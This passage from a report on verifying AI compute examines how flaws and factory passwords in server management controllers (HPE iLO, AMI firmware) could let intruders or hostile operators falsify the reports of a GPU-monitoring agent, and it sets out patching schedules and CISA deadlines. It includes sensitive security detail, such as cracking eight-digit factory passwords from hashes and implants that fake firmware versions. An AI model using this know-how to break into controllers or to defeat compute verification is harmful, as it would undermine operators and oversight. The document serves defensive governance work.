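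Moore's figures also show how suddenly a fleet can become vulnerable. With the flaws known before the 2026 study, an attacker could have broken into 8.3% of the internal sample without a password. The new flaws raised that share to 29.2%, and from 2.0% to 22.9% in the 125,430-device internet snapshot. (Another set of Moore's slides, *DEFCON34 LightsOut*, gives increases from 12% to 30% internally and from 8% to 21% externally, but those figures also include default and weak passwords.) The machines themselves had not changed. An operator who has installed every available update could have hundreds of vulnerable servers the next day, with no fix to install until the server maker releases one.

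### Current firmware with the factory password

An up-to-date controller can still be easy to break into. In the same research, Moore found 694 HPE controllers still using their factory-set passwords. They belonged to 84 organizations, and only six of the controllers were on the public internet. Of the 694 controllers, 269 were running the last firmware version that HPE released for iLO 4.

HPE gives each server its own factory password and prints it on a label, which is safer than using one password for a whole product line. But many of the older passwords are just eight digits, and a single GPU can try all 100 million combinations in seconds once an attacker gets the password's hash from the controller.

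Nearly all the factory passwords Moore recovered were on older machines. Among controllers that disclosed an administrator's hash, Moore recovered them from 669 of 7,816 iLO 4 controllers (8.6%), one of 4,185 iLO 5 controllers and none of 2,342 iLO 6 controllers. This is weak evidence that owners of newer servers change their passwords, because HPE also uses passwords that mix letters and digits, and Moore has not searched all of those combinations.

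How companies set up servers also seems to matter. About 70% of the 694 were blade servers, which administrators usually configure through a shared enclosure without logging in to each controller. Large GPU sites also configure servers in bulk, so the same mistake could affect all 1,000 servers at the example site.

The 694 controllers also provide rare data on how up to date controller firmware is. About 39% had the final iLO 4 version, and the rest had older or unrecorded versions. But their owners had neglected the password, so their firmware is probably more outdated than average.

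### Updating the example site

The operator of the example site could handle each update as follows:

1. **Inventory.** List every controller's model, firmware version and end-of-support date, and match the list against the server makers' security notices. The agent's firmware inventory can supply the versions.
2. **Test group.** Install the update on ten servers that include every model at the site. Check that the agent still reports all the GPUs, that its readings still change at the normal rate, and that the license check still works.
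3. **Staged update.** Update 50 servers a week, counting the test group in the first batch, and stop if several controllers fail to restart.
4. **Verification.** Ask each controller for signed measurements of its new firmware, because an implant like iLOBleed can fake a version number. If the controllers can't sign measurements, an inspector can read the flash chips of a random sample.
5. **Password rotation.** Replace factory passwords, and any others that an intruder might have obtained through the flaw. Moore recommends a different username as well as a different password for each controller, since an attacker needs a valid username to get a hash.
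6. **Network isolation.** Keep the controllers on their own management network, ideally with each one on a separate segment so that an intruder can't move from one to the next. The agent's reports can leave through a single gateway.
7. **Retirement.** When a server maker stops releasing fixes, replace the controller or remove it from the scheme. Before it leaves the site, erase its passwords and signing key and delete it from the verifier's register.

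The operator can isolate controllers and change passwords without the server maker, so it should start both on the day it learns of the flaw. Lava's researchers say stronger passwords won't solve the problem while IPMI remains open to the internet, according to SecurityBrief UK. They also found that one password often works on several controllers at the same site, Techzine reports.

Staging is worth the delay because a bad update can do as much damage as an intruder. If an update that permanently disables one controller in 100 were installed everywhere at once, about ten servers would need repairs. In a test group of ten, the chance of at least one failure is about 10%. It rises to 63% by the end of the second week, when 100 servers have the update. The test group is much better at catching faults that affect every server of a given model.

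### What a 20-week update means for the verifier

At 50 servers a week, the example site needs 20 weeks to patch its fleet. If it had used Lenovo servers with the AMI flaw and started on April 17, 2025, it would have finished on September 4, nearly six months after AMI released the fix. On June 25, when CISA listed the flaw as exploited, 550 servers holding 4,400 GPUs would still have been unpatched.

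A flaw that lets the owner falsify the agent's reports would be more serious for the verifier. Each server waits an average of 10.5 weeks for the fix, so the fleet spends 10,500 server-weeks without it. A training run that reaches the EU's threshold takes about 5,200 server-weeks at this site. The servers waiting for the fix could therefore perform about 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the threshold, while the verifier had no good reason to believe their reports.

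The verifier should record patch status for each server, not for the site as a whole. Until a server passes the verification step, the verifier should check that server's reports against rack meters and GPU signatures. Updating whole racks together, about 12 or 13 a week, would make this easier, because each meter would then cover servers in the same state.

A hostile operator would want to choose which servers to update last. The verifier can prevent this by choosing at random which racks to update each week. A large hidden training run would then lose some of its unpatched servers every week.

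Patching a flaw in a controller's firmware doesn't make the controller's old reports reliable. Someone may have exploited the flaw before researchers published it, so the verifier may have to recheck reports going back to the day the operator installed the vulnerable version. Old rack-meter records would be especially useful for these checks.

If the agent also withholds power, the verifier has to be careful about requiring new firmware for license renewal. If licenses last 30 days and the requirement takes effect immediately, only four batches would be finished before the first month ended, and about 800 lawful servers would lose their licenses.

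The pace is also too slow for routine updates. Four releases a year would mean 4,000 installations, but 50 a week is only 2,600 a year. To keep up, the site would have to update 77 servers a week, or skip some releases and give each server the latest version at its next update. Going faster shouldn't be technically difficult, because standard tools can update many controllers at once and some controllers can restart without stopping the host. The pace is limited by how much risk the operator will accept and how many staff it has to handle failures.

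### Support contracts and end-of-life models

Some server makers give firmware fixes only to their own customers, as Quanta did for the Pantsdown vulnerability. A company that bought its servers used, or through a reseller that has since closed, might have no way to download a fix. A smuggler would have the same problem but might prefer to leave the firmware unpatched, because the flaw could help defeat the agent.

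A governance scheme could require operators to keep a support contract for every licensed server. It would also need server makers to commit to an end-of-support date, because security fixes eventually stop even for paying customers. The 269 HPE controllers on the last iLO 4 release had reached that point. Any flaw left in that release will remain as long as the machines are in use.

Retiring servers with outdated controllers would be expensive at an AI site. Each server at the example site holds $200,000 worth of GPUs, and no operator will scrap them for that reason. If the board takes a plug-in controller card, the operator could replace the card. Otherwise, the verifier could stop relying on the controller and use rack meters, more frequent inspections and GPU signatures collected through the host. The extra inspections would raise annual costs, which would give the operator some reason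 to move the GPUs to a supported server.

A directive that CISA issued in February 2026, BOD 26-02, gives US civilian agencies 12 to 18 months to replace unsupported equipment at the edge of their networks, such as firewalls and routers, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Replace End-of-Support Edge Devices Within 18 Months* (2026). The directive doesn't apply to server controllers, but it is a precedent for setting deadlines to retire them once they are unsupported.

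### Government patching deadlines

Two other CISA directives do apply to controllers. Like BOD 26-02, they bind civilian federal agencies, not private companies, but a verifier could borrow from them.

The older directive, CISA's *BOD 23-02* from June 2023, covers management interfaces exposed to the internet. It gives agencies 14 days from discovering one to take it off the public internet or put separate access controls in front of it. Its guidance names HPE's iLO and Dell's iDRAC as examples and says such interfaces should never be directly reachable from the internet. It accepts several arrangements, including a management network that administrators can enter only through one designated machine.

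The newer one, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), came out on June 10 and sets patching deadlines. The deadline depends on whether the device is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether it gives them total or partial control. DePinto and Wang's *How CISA's BOD 26-04 changes vulnerability prioritization* reproduces the full list of deadlines, and the table shows those for flaws that give total control.

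| On CISA's list? | Can attackers automate it? | Device exposed to the internet | Device not exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3 days, with forensic triage | 3 days, with forensic triage |
| Yes | No | 3 days, with forensic triage | 14 days |
| No | Yes | 3 days | 60 days |
| No | No | 14 days | Next system upgrade |

CISA rates the AMI flaw as exploited and automatable, and as giving an attacker total control. Under the new rules, an agency would have three days to fix it, even on an isolated network, compared with the 21 days CISA allowed in 2025. Isolation would have extended the deadline to 60 days only before the flaw was added to the list.

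At 50 servers a week, the example site would update about 21 servers in three days. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), calls the timelines "bordering on unrealistic" and notes that the directive doesn't address flaws that have no patch yet. Owners of Lenovo servers may have waited up to 37 days for a patch in 2025. But few flaws should need to be fixed within three days. Tenable reports that when CISA analyzed one large agency, 1% of its vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade.

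Forensic triage means checking whether someone has already broken into the device. According to Inside Privacy's summary of its guidance, CISA tells agencies to collect evidence before they patch, starting with data in memory that disappears when a machine loses power. Updating a controller normally restarts it, which would erase traces of an intruder who had never written to flash. An operator may have no tool for copying a controller's memory, so the verifier should ask whether it has one before an emergency.

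Agencies and cloud companies certified to serve the government must meet these deadlines from December 7, 2026, although FedRAMP (2026), the program that certifies the companies, allows them a grace period until March 7, 2027. Some operators of AI servers may therefore need a faster process anyway.

CISA's priorities suit a verifier that worries mainly about outsiders, but they are a poor fit for one that must guard against a hostile operator. A flaw that only the operator would want to exploit might never get onto CISA's list, because nobody would report its use. If attackers couldn't automate the exploit and the controller was on a private network, the fix could wait until the next system upgrade, even if the flaw let an administrator replace the agent.

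A verifier would therefore need its own deadline for patching any flaw that lets an administrator change the agent, its settings or its reports. Patching within fourteen days of the server maker's release would be demanding but possible. The example site would have to update 500 servers a week, ten times its normal pace, and the verifier would have to rely on meters and inspections until the maker released the fix.
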